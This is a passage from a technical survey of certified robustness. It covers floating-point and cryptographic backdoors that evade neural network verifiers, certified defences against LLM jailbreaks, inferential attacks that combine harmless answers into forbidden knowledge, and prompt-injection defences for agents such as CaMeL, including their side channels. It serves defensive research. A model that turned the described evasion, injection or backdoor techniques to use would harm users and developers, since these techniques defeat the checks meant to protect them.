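Verifiers that missed a backdoor reported about the same results for the backdoored network as for the clean one. MIPVerify, for example, certified 97 of the 100 images for a network that misclassifies almost every image in 32-bit arithmetic. This result is the most worrying in practice, because nine of the ten verifier configurations calculate in 64 bits, while deployed networks commonly use 32.

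The evidence on the order of addition is weaker. The backdoor that fooled every verifier was never active in the environments tested. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should catch it anyway, because it is very hard to work out every order a complex system might use. They also attribute the four successes against the harder version to luck, because the theory behind those verifiers does not guarantee success.

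The attacker supplies the network and knows something about where it will run. Someone who trains a network and keeps control of its weights does not face this attacker. The paper acknowledges that its backdoors are easy to spot because they use very large weights, and that its aim was theoretical. The developers of DeepPoly and DeepZ had claimed that their verifiers were sound under floating-point arithmetic. That claim is correct for the real-number network but not for every deployment, so users had no warning of this limit.

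### Earlier attacks on rounding

Rounding can invalidate a certificate either when the network runs or when the certifier does its own calculations. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed the first problem by attacking MIPVerify's assumption that the running network matches the verifier's description of it. Their first attacker could choose the images but not the network. They started from dimmed test images for which the certificate only just held, and searched for a nearby image that the network labelled differently. Across 64 images and five ways of running the network, they succeeded in 82 of 320 cases.

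CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, did not certify any of the dimmed MNIST images. Jia and Rinard then considered a second attacker who could also supply the network, and in that case CROWN issued a false certificate too. They criticized papers on network verification for rarely discussing floating-point error.

Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, attacked the verifier's calculations instead. Some verifiers assume that the general optimisation software they rely on solves its equations accurately, and the attack broke that assumption. When Szász's team repeated it, three verifiers that use optimisation missed the backdoor, while those that only propagate bounds detected it.

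*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) presents an attack that exploits rounding errors in the radius a certifier computes. If rounding makes the radius slightly too large, an image just inside it can have a different label. The attack doesn't need a specially built network or a specially chosen starting image. It succeeded on more than half of random linear classifiers, and on up to 15% of images for a neural network. Those rates come from measuring the size of each change in floating-point arithmetic, which can round down. When the size was measured with a guaranteed upper bound, the rates were lower but still above zero.

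Jin and colleagues found that subtracting a safety margin from every radius was not always enough, even with a margin of 0.1, because the rounding error grows with the number of inputs and operations. They recommend interval arithmetic, which makes the radius correct for the real-number network but does not guarantee that it holds when the network runs on hardware.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured how much the difference between real and floating-point arithmetic matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. He studied a certifier that is itself formally verified and calculates without rounding. Its developers had disclosed that its certificates assume the network runs in real arithmetic. For three ordinary networks, false certificates existed only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search of ordinary image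 files found no false certificates at the radii people use in practice.

The results changed when an adversary controlled the weights. Murray altered the MNIST network so that its rounding errors were about a million times larger, while its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 7.9% of certificates were false. The altered networks are almost identical to the originals over the real numbers, so a certifier that assumes real arithmetic cannot distinguish them.

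### When the supplier hides a backdoor

Exact arithmetic would not remove every danger from a malicious supplier. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make a tiny change to any application, such as altering the last digits of the amount, and get the loan approved. The paper proves, for two kinds of inspection, that the bank may be unable to detect the backdoor.

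In the first, the bank can submit applications to the classifier but cannot examine its weights. The company can then add a backdoor to any classifier with a digital signature, a code that only the key's owner can produce but anyone can check. The backdoor acts only when the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers disagree. The proof relies on the basic assumption of modern cryptography, that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

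In the second theorem, the bank has all the weights and the training data. The theorem covers only certain training methods, which fill the network's first layer with random numbers and then train the next layer. The company follows the method exactly, except that it draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. To tell these numbers from properly drawn ones, the bank would have to solve lattice problems that researchers believe are hard and that much of the newer, quantum-resistant cryptography relies on. A similar result holds for another small network under a different hardness assumption.

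Where a training method allows an undetectable backdoor, an efficient and sound certifier can certify almost no inputs of honestly trained networks at a radius larger than the backdoor's changes. If it certified more, anyone could detect the backdoor by counting certificates, which contradicts the theorem. The count for a backdoored network would be zero, because every input has a nearby one with a different label. The theorem doesn't make any sound certificate false, but it limits which certificates a buyer can hope to get.

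Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that both constructions for hiding a backdoor from a bank with full access work only for networks with one hidden layer. In the construction based on lattice problems, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so it shows that a backdoor can be hidden but not that the backdoor gives its owner an ability others lack.

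Their own construction works for deep networks and gives the key's owner a provable advantage. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The backdoored and honest networks are then so similar statistically that even someone with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. Here, though, the key lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. A certified radius doesn't protect against this, because it only covers inputs that are close together.

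The supplier also needs control of something besides the training labels, such as the random numbers used in training or the weights themselves, to hide a backdoor's trigger as securely as a cryptographic key. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who plant a backdoor only by labelling some training examples, a common attack on language models. Any training procedure that learns the trigger from those labels would also let a defender learn it, given the model's weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. These may be hard to obtain.

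A buyer could therefore demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed training method on the agreed data, with random numbers that the supplier did not choose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss this remedy, but producing the proof takes much more work than the training alone. The remedy is also much harder to apply when the buyer depends on the supplier's expertise to design the training than when the supplier provides only computing power. Further training by the buyer may not help, because the same paper shows that a supplier can build a network that such training leaves unchanged.

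A defender can also make the backdoor useless without finding it. Randomized smoothing does this if the noise is large compared with the input changes that trigger the backdoor, but a supplier who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use larger changes. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor using only the model's answers. Whether this works depends on the pattern of the correct labels, which the attacker does not control.

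### Verifying the network that actually runs

For rounding itself, the most direct remedy is to include it in the proof. The certifier that Murray studied compares two quantities. One is the margin, the gap between the network's highest score and each of the others. The other is Lε, the most that this margin can shrink when the image changes by up to ε. Murray's new certifier also subtracts two limits on rounding error, and certifies an image only if, for every competing label,

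> m(x) − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

Here m(x) is the deployed network's margin for the image x. E₁ bounds the effect of rounding at x, and E₂ bounds it for every image within distance ε of x. The proof needs both because L is valid only for the real-number network. It first compares the deployed network with the real-number one at x, then uses L to bound the change in the real-number network between x and a nearby image, and finally compares the two networks again at that image.

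The limits hold for any order in which the computer adds a neuron's inputs, although the machine-checked version of the proof covers only one order. Murray's certifier rejected every known false certificate and takes a few milliseconds per image. On MNIST, the share of certified images fell only from 95.7% to 95.5%. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, or to 33.0% with extra measurements from a 64-bit run. At 16-bit precision, the certifier cannot certify any images. The proof does not cover operations that chips merge for speed or code written for particular hardware, and the program that runs the checks is not verified.

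Developers can also try to verify the network's code with general software verifiers, which already model floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 examples, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and an incorrect one on 3%.

Alternatively, the operator can make the network always run with the same precision and order of addition as in the proof. This is an environmental assumption, so the operator can enforce it, but doing so means giving up fast, mature GPU libraries and redesigning how sums run in parallel. Jia and Rinard suggest limiting weights and intermediate values to coarse steps, so that rounding to the nearest step removes any numerical error. They note that researchers know less about training and verifying such networks.

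None of this helps a customer whose network runs on someone else's computers. The provider might use a smaller model to save money, or might alter the results. TAO, a system built by Yao and colleagues, accepts small differences when the network is run again, because requiring an identical answer would fail honest providers whose hardware rounds differently.

In TAO, the model's owner first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and of the sequence of operations. The provider then runs the network and publishes a fingerprint of the input and result. The result becomes final unless someone challenges it within a set time. A challenger runs the network again, and if the results differ too much, the two sides repeatedly divide the calculation until they reach a single operation they disagree on. TAO then checks that operation in one of two ways.

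The first check uses a proved limit on the rounding error that standard floating-point arithmetic can cause. The second uses limits based on the differences the developers measured between several types of GPU, and a small committee votes on whether the result falls within them. For language models, the measured limits are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the proved ones. In tests where a malicious provider tried to change the final answer while staying within the limits, up to 2.4% of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded against the proved limits alone, and none succeeded against the measured limits. The measured limits were therefore the better defence in these tests, but they are unproved and depend on an honest majority on the committee.

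Yao and colleagues state their main assumptions, including that the hardware follows the floating-point standard and that challengers have about as much computing power as the provider. TAO mainly suits models whose weights are public. In normal use, it added 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B. But TAO checks only that the provider ran the agreed network, so a provider who faithfully runs a network with one of Goldwasser's backdoors passes every check.

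## Language models certified against harmful prompts

A large language model (LLM) reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal et al., 2023) cites an attack that added 20 tokens of gibberish to the end of harmful requests, after which GPT-3.5 refused as few as 16% of them. The attacker here is the user who types the prompt, not someone who hides instructions in a document that the model reads.

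Text has no measure of small changes as natural as those for images. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that the noise used in randomized smoothing makes no sense for tokens, because tokens are discrete. *AdaptDel* (2025) measures changes by edit distance, the fewest tokens one must insert, delete or substitute to turn one text into another. Its certificate covers every text within a given number of edits of the input. But edit distance doesn't reliably measure changes in meaning. Deleting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning with a single edit, and a faithful paraphrase can replace almost every word.

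Like Gilmer's spammer, someone writing a jailbreak doesn't need to keep the change small. Kumar and colleagues point out that the added gibberish can be longer than the request itself. Their certificate therefore applies instead when the attacker leaves the original request in the prompt word for word and only adds tokens, up to a stated number.

### Erase-and-check

The erase-and-check method works with any safety filter, a program that labels text as harmful or safe. In the simplest version, the attacker may add tokens only at the end of the prompt. The defender runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a chosen maximum of d erased tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the defender blocks the prompt.

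Suppose the filter flags the plain request P, and an attacker adds a string α of at most d tokens. One of the erased versions is exactly P, so the filter flags it and the prompt is blocked. The argument uses nothing about α except its length. If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, the theorem states that

> E[erase-and-check(P + α)] ≥ E[filter(P)], for every α of at most d tokens

where E is the average over a set or distribution of harmful requests. The defender can therefore measure the certified detection rate without running a single attack, by testing the filter on plain requests. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the rate was 92% on 520 harmful requests. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, it was 100% on 120.

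Erasing suffixes of every length up to d is essential. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a defence that always deletes the last two tokens. It removes any two-token suffix, but fails against an attacker who adds only one token.

The amount of computation required depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For example, if the attacker adds 20 tokens to a harmful request of 10 tokens, the defender receives 30 tokens and sets d to 20.

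| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block, anywhere | 411 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 1.05 billion |

Kumar and colleagues' method erases tokens from a prompt and runs a safety filter on the original and each shortened version. Guarding a 30-token prompt against up to 20 added tokens takes 21 checks if the added tokens are all at the end, and 411 if they form a single block anywhere in the prompt. If they can be scattered, the method must check every way of erasing up to 20 of the 30 tokens, which is more than a billion versions. In the scattered case, checking for six added tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, even with the faster filter. Each extra check also adds a chance of flagging a harmless prompt, though with Llama 2 as the filter and suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the method still passed 97% of safe prompts.

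Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the Llama 2 version is ineffective for the other 8% of harmful requests. The theorem holds for every suffix, but the detection rate it guarantees is an average over requests. An attacker who can choose the request may choose one that the filter misses.

### Later certificates for prompts

SmoothLLM, another early defence, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks declines gradually as more characters change. It assumes instead that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes, and derives its bounds from two known kinds of attack. The new assumption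 is more believable for those attacks, but new attacks may still work after more character changes than it allows for.

Two certified defences from 2026 also build on smoothing. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* describes a defence that randomly leaves out parts of the prompt instead of adding noise. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* presents a method that works on closed models and a theoretical analysis that applies to any smoothing defence.

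A certificate against arbitrary token changes would cover more attackers than one against suffixes, but it is much harder to obtain, so *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* reports the two separately. A single certificate covering both would be hardly any stronger than the one for arbitrary changes alone.

### Rewording and long conversations

The proof of erase-and-check holds only if the filter recognises one of the erased versions as harmful. If someone rewords the request, there may be no such version, and the guarantee then depends on whether the filter recognises the new wording. Kumar and colleagues disclosed this limit and left it to future work to certify against changes to the harmful request itself.

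Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested erase-and-check on fluent prompts that break its assumption of a removable suffix, and found an average attack success rate of 13.16% with the defence and 13.33% without it. The average combines a fall from 56% to 43% in the most vulnerable of the six models with rises in three models that had refused everything without the defence. A filter that only blocks prompts should not cause such rises, so the experiment is weak evidence about the size of any effect, but it is clear without the experiment that the theorem does not cover these prompts.

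The guarantee also applies to one prompt at a time, and small risks add up over a conversation. *TRACE* (2026) gives the arithmetic. If every turn has at least a chance p of producing an unsafe response, given that no earlier turn has, then the chance of at least one unsafe response in T turns is at least

> 1 − (1 − p)^T

If each turn independently has a 1% chance of an unsafe response, the chance of at least one is 18% after 20 turns and about 40% after 50. Certificates weaken in the same way. If a certificate guarantees a safe response with 95% probability on each turn, multiplying these probabilities guarantees only about 60% for a ten-turn conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve on this by grouping the states of a conversation into "modes" and separately bounding the chance of staying safe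 within a mode and the chance of moving safely to another.

A conversation can also become unsafe without any single unsafe turn. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this conversational risk accumulation. A filter that judges each message separately would miss this risk even if it judged every message correctly. The paper proposes scoring the whole session instead.

### Harmless answers that add up

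In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of adversary. A security adversary wants the model to produce an output from a forbidden set, and either succeeds or fails. The model is secure if no prompt produces such an output. An inferential adversary wants to learn the answer to a forbidden question, and may do so without any forbidden output by combining permitted answers to other questions.

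Success for an inferential adversary is a matter of degree. Let q be the forbidden question and h the record of the attacker's exchanges with the model. The attacker believes a possible answer a with probability p(a | q) beforehand and p(a | h, q) afterwards. The score is

> s = Σ p(a | h, q) × log( p(a | h, q) / p(a | q) )

with the sum taken over the answers that count as dangerous knowledge. An attacker whose belief in the one correct answer rises from 10% to 90% scores 1.98, using natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but scores only 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't believe the answer.

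A model that never produces a forbidden output can still help an adversary who gathers harmful information from permitted ones. Glukhov and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. Their attack extracted more information than an established jailbreak method, and the difference was statistically significant in three of four comparisons. On the biology questions, with one of the two attacking models, their attack scored 0.95 on average and the jailbreak scored 0.43. The safety filters also flagged it less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. The proxy is limited, because picking the right option is much easier than carrying out a harmful plan.

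They call their defence information censorship. A provider achieves it with limits k and ε if the attacker's expected score is at most ε for every set of k questions and every starting belief in a stated collection. One way to do this is to return the model's real answer with a set probability and a blank otherwise. That probability is ε divided by the most that a single answer could leak on average, capped at 1.

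Limiting the total leak over several questions quickly makes a model less useful. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the total is at most the sum of the limits on each question plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. Suppose the worst single question leaks 1.0 on average, and the provider will accept a total leak of 0.1 over ten questions. Even if the dependence term is zero, each question may leak only 0.01, so the model can answer just 1% of the time. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that its usefulness to honest users falls in proportion, to 1% of what it was.

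A second theorem covers every possible censorship mechanism. It caps how much an honest user can learn at the sum of ε, an amount that grows with the difference between the user's question and the attacker's, and whatever the answer reveals about harmless conclusions. A model could therefore still help someone whose question is unrelated to the attacker's. But a doctor treating a poisoning may need much the same facts as a poisoner, so the cap on what the doctor can learn is low.

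The guarantee itself rests on the demanding assumptions that the provider knows roughly what attackers already believe and can count one attacker's questions across accounts. The definition also fixes the k questions in advance, so it does not directly cover an attacker who chooses each question after reading the last answer. Glukhov and colleagues' conclusion that "robustness provides a false sense of safety" is stronger than their theorems support, because blocking direct answers still stops attackers who can't work out the rest for themselves.

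### Guarantees over a distribution of prompts

In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) bound the probability of a catastrophic response in a randomly drawn conversation, rather than trying to rule out every such response. They argue that among so many possible conversations, at least one will always make a given model produce catastrophic output, so a yes-or-no guarantee would fail for every model and could not distinguish between them. Their framework, C3LLM, links questions with similar meanings in a network, draws sequences of questions from it, and has a judge model label the responses. For the worst model they tested, the lower bound on the probability of a catastrophic response was as high as 70%.

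Such bounds are confidence intervals. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, present a programming language for describing prompt distributions and certifying models on them. In one test, they showed the vision-language model Qwen2-VL 200 simulated driving scenes in heavy rain and asked whether a right turn was possible. A right turn was possible in every scene, but the model answered correctly only 6% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over scenes drawn in the same way, is 3% to 10%. The Clopper–Pearson method used to compute such intervals produces one containing the true accuracy in at least 95% of repeated experiments.

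When a test finds no failures at all, the upper bound has a simple formula. If the true failure rate were u, the chance of n clean results in a row would be (1 − u)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the bound

> u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Wang and colleagues consider conversations of five questions, each chosen from 100, which makes 10 billion possible conversations. If all are equally likely, many could still fail even if every tested conversation passes.

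| Conversations tested without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Conversations that could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 million |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 300,000 |

Instead of drawing conversations at random, an attacker who finds one that reliably makes the model fail can reuse it and succeed every time, whatever the model's average failure rate. That conversation may also come from outside the distribution that the researchers tested. In the general form of a security claim, the class A contains a single attacker, who follows a fixed random procedure. One of C3LLM's distributions adjusts to the model's refusals, but by a rule that the researchers set in advance.

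The certified rates for erase-and-check are also averages over test requests. Even if its 120 test requests were a random sample of all harmful requests, a perfect score would be consistent with the DistilBERT filter missing up to 2.5% of all harmful requests. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) ranks guarantees as empirical, distributional or universal, according to how many adversarial scenarios they cover. Erase-and-check's guarantee falls into two of these categories, because it is universal over short suffixes and distributional over requests.

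*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies an upper bound on the share of attacks that a safety filter misses. It lists as a formal assumption that the malicious examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Attackers break that assumption if they change their methods after the filter is deployed.

### Bounds on every response to a prompt

Sampling also leaves uncertainty about each prompt, because a model can respond to the same prompt in many ways. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) removes this uncertainty by exploring the tree of possible responses, starting with the most probable, and judging each complete response by a fixed rule. If the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 70% and the unacceptable ones 12%, the model's chance of responding acceptably is between 70% and 88%. These limits are certain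 for that prompt and rule.

The researchers drew 300 prompts from a distribution that combined ordinary requests with adversarial instructions. They called a prompt risky if the chance of an acceptable response was below 90%. In a test of whether models reveal private email addresses, at least 42% of the distribution was risky for each of five open-weight models, with 95% confidence.

Wadhwa and colleagues state that these results hold only for the weights and prompts examined, for responses up to a maximum length (16 or 32 tokens in their tests), and for one setting of temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Changing the settings can greatly change the result. Chaudhary and colleagues used BEAVER in a similar privacy test of Qwen3-4B and found that the chance of not revealing an address was between 52% and 76%, on average. Sampling one response per prompt with the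 model's default settings gave 94% to 99%. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can change its settings, so the higher interval would mislead a developer worried about such users.

A high average failure rate implies a bad worst case, because an attacker's best prompt is at least as effective as the average one. If 42% of a distribution is risky, an attacker who can use prompts from it can easily find a risky one. A low average failure rate, however, does not limit how effective the best attack can be. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that if failures are so rare that no sample contains one, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the failure rate is zero, and a nonzero bound may require an enormous number of samples.

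### Where an average is the right measure

Averages are useful when nobody is choosing inputs to cause a failure. An accuracy of 3% to 10% in rain is therefore a meaningful estimate for a driver, provided that the simulated scenes resemble real roads. Similarly, an average is useful to a company that wants to know how often ordinary customers will see a toxic response.

Comparing models is another good use, and the one Wang and colleagues had in mind. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest publishing a certified rate of risky prompts with each model. A company adopting the model could then recompute the rate for the prompts it expects from its own users, since a rate certified on one distribution may not hold on another.

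Chaudhary and colleagues describe statistical certification as providing "the strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments". They reason that some failures are inevitable when a model accepts so many possible inputs. That may be right for a language model's overall behaviour, but with erase-and-check a defender can sometimes prove a worst-case guarantee against a narrower attacker. For a service whose main threat is automated suffixes, that guarantee may be more useful than an average over a broader set of prompts.

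## Agents designed to resist hidden instructions

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as functions that read email, search the web or make payments. Its user may be honest, but the agent reads emails, web pages and documents that other people wrote. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in that material, and the model obeys it as if it came from the user. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

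Prompt injection is possible because instructions and data reach the model as a single stream of text. Some developers train models to ignore instructions in data, and others mark untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites research in which adaptive attacks got past twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, though most of these defences had been reported to have near-zero attack success rates.

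### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which limits what a model fooled by hidden instructions can make the agent do, but doesn't make the model harder to fool. It follows an idea of Simon Willison's and uses one language model that plans but never reads untrusted data, and another that reads untrusted data but has no tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's developers, describes the design.

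Suppose a user writes, "Read the invoice Acme emailed me, pay Acme what I owe, and send my manager a summary." The user's address book already holds Acme's account number.

1. The planning model sees only this request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short Python program that fetches the email, extracts the amount, looks up Acme's account, makes the payment, and summarises the invoice for the manager.
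2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the email in a variable, which the planning model never sees. When the program needs something from the email, such as the amount, the second, "quarantined" model reads it and returns an answer.
3. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so the amount and the summary both carry the email's label.
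4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their labels against a security policy. A policy might refuse to email private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it, or to pay an account number that came from an untrusted source.

An attacker who controls the text of the invoice could try several things.

| What the hidden text tries to do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Forward the mailbox to an outsider | Blocked, because the program contains no such call |
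| Redirect the payment to another account | Blocked, because the account number comes from the address book |
| Raise the amount from $400 to $4,000 | Permitted, unless the policy refuses amounts taken from emails, and then honest invoices fail too |
| Make the summary omit a penalty clause | Permitted |

The two permitted attacks don't change the sequence of actions the user wanted. A policy based on labels can't block the false summary without also blocking a true summary of the same email, because both would carry the same labels.

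CaMeL therefore controls an agent's actions much more tightly than the content those actions carry. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes the same difference using two terms from software security: control-flow integrity, which restricts where execution can go, and data-flow integrity, which restricts which inputs can influence data. CaMeL's labels and policies do restrict data flows, but they track where a value came from, not whether it is true.

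According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), the CaMeL paper explicitly lists attacks that only produce misleading text as a non-goal. This exclusion doesn't match the paper's title, since a hidden instruction that falsifies a summary is also a prompt injection. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues more broadly that defences that separate data from instructions fail to detect attacks that manipulate the context.

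### The property and its assumptions

Peters-Gill and colleagues say that an agent has control-flow integrity if its tool calls always follow a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. They call an agent CaMeL-secure under a policy S if it has this property and something enforces S on every tool call. In the general form of a security claim, this becomes:

> Whatever text the tools return, and whatever the quarantined model answers, every tool call follows the plan and satisfies S.

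The plan may contain branches, such as "if the invoice is overdue, pay today; otherwise, schedule the payment". Untrusted data can't add a branch, but it can determine which one the agent takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering" and don't count it as a violation.

The claim assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, that the interpreter works correctly, and that each data source has the right label. Dongol lists seven such assumptions for a similar class of agents, and some are easy to break by accident. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders is not a trusted source. Displaying a reply must not load an image from the attacker's server, because the attacker would see the request. The claim doesn't cover an agent whose browser bypasses the monitor. A careful operator can enforce these assumptions because they concern the agent's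 environment.

Errors in the policy are harder to notice. If the policy has no rule about payment amounts, paying an inflated invoice satisfies it, and the agent is still CaMeL-secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave the agents in their experiments an empty policy, which reduces CaMeL-security to control-flow integrity.

CaMeL also lacks a proof. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that it has no soundness theorem and that its developers call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Dongol describes its security as argued by design rather than proved. But Moon and Varshney, whose work proves properties of an agent framework, list CaMeL's interpreter among the targets of formal verification. A reader of that list could easily think CaMeL has a formal guarantee that its developers never gave.

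### Leaks that the labels miss

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* says that CaMeL's developers, in their own paper, demonstrated two working side channels, discussed a timing channel that their implementation mitigates, and concluded that CaMeL "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks".

Garby and colleagues describe two ways for secrets to escape CaMeL's tracking. The first breaks the assumption that labels follow every influence of a secret. CaMeL updates labels only on the branch a program takes, but a secret can also affect a value through the branch not taken. The second breaks the assumption that tracking covers all the surrounding code. An ordinary retry loop outside the interpreter can rerun a blocked plan, and each run may reveal one bit, so an attacker could eventually learn the whole secret. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes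 these leaks to the choice of Python, whose flexible types and exceptions make it difficult to guarantee strong control over information flow.

The classic standard for such guarantees is noninterference, which requires that nothing an attacker observes depends on secret data. Dongol considers it too strict for useful agents. For example, users want a scheduling assistant to reveal their free hours to anyone who requests a meeting. Dongol instead compares the real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it doesn't let an attacker distinguish any two secret values that the reference agent would keep indistinguishable.

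Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle to check 25 small example agents against this standard. An agent with CaMeL-style labels was secure whatever its quarantined model answered, but only because the policy blocked even the honest reply, so the attacker received nothing. In another example, the plan sent a public 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Every message passed the policy check, but the choice between them leaked private information. Peters-Gill's definition would class this as permitted branch steering. CaMeL's strict mode also labels values with the conditions that led to them, which should prevent this leak, but Dongol leaves checking it to future work.

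Dongol also proves a general theorem about a simpler defence. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call. Under this defence, every plan is relatively secure. The theorem assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing, that each injection triggers at most one call, and that when the model obeys an injection doesn't depend on secrets. It doesn't cover injections that do harm without leaking anything, such as by deleting files. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) extends the approach to integrity.

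Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value has a label and every operation passes labels on. They proved a form of noninterference for all programs in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent runs. The guarantee still allows information to leak through whether a program finishes. Many tasks require acting on untrusted data, so a plan can explicitly "endorse" a value, which means treating it as trusted. They also proved that endorsing a value doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

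The agent was attacked in 1,296 runs, and the attack succeeded in two. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The paper treats this attack as out of scope for any defence based on information flow, since stopping it would require judging whether the text itself looks suspicious.

### When one agent instructs another

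CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but an agent's "user" may be another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent passed work to two others, with CaMeL protecting all three. The coordinator treated text from a database as untrusted data, then included it in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and sent job applicants' details to an outside address.

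They also prove that if any tool in a hierarchy of two or more agents returns untrusted data, and the agents are flexible enough to pass results to one another, then some user request makes one agent's plan depend on that data. The system as a whole then lacks control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it individually. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

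### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals, set in a simulated office, bank, Slack workspace and travel service. Garby and colleagues recount that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation. One was the payment described in a file, which CaMeL's threat model excludes. The other was arguably not an attack, because the agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word and the benchmark's text matching counted the quotation as a successful attack.

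Others have since rerun CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) used an adapter to test the released code on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with CaMeL's policies on and off.

| Model | Policies | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks, of completed runs |
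|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

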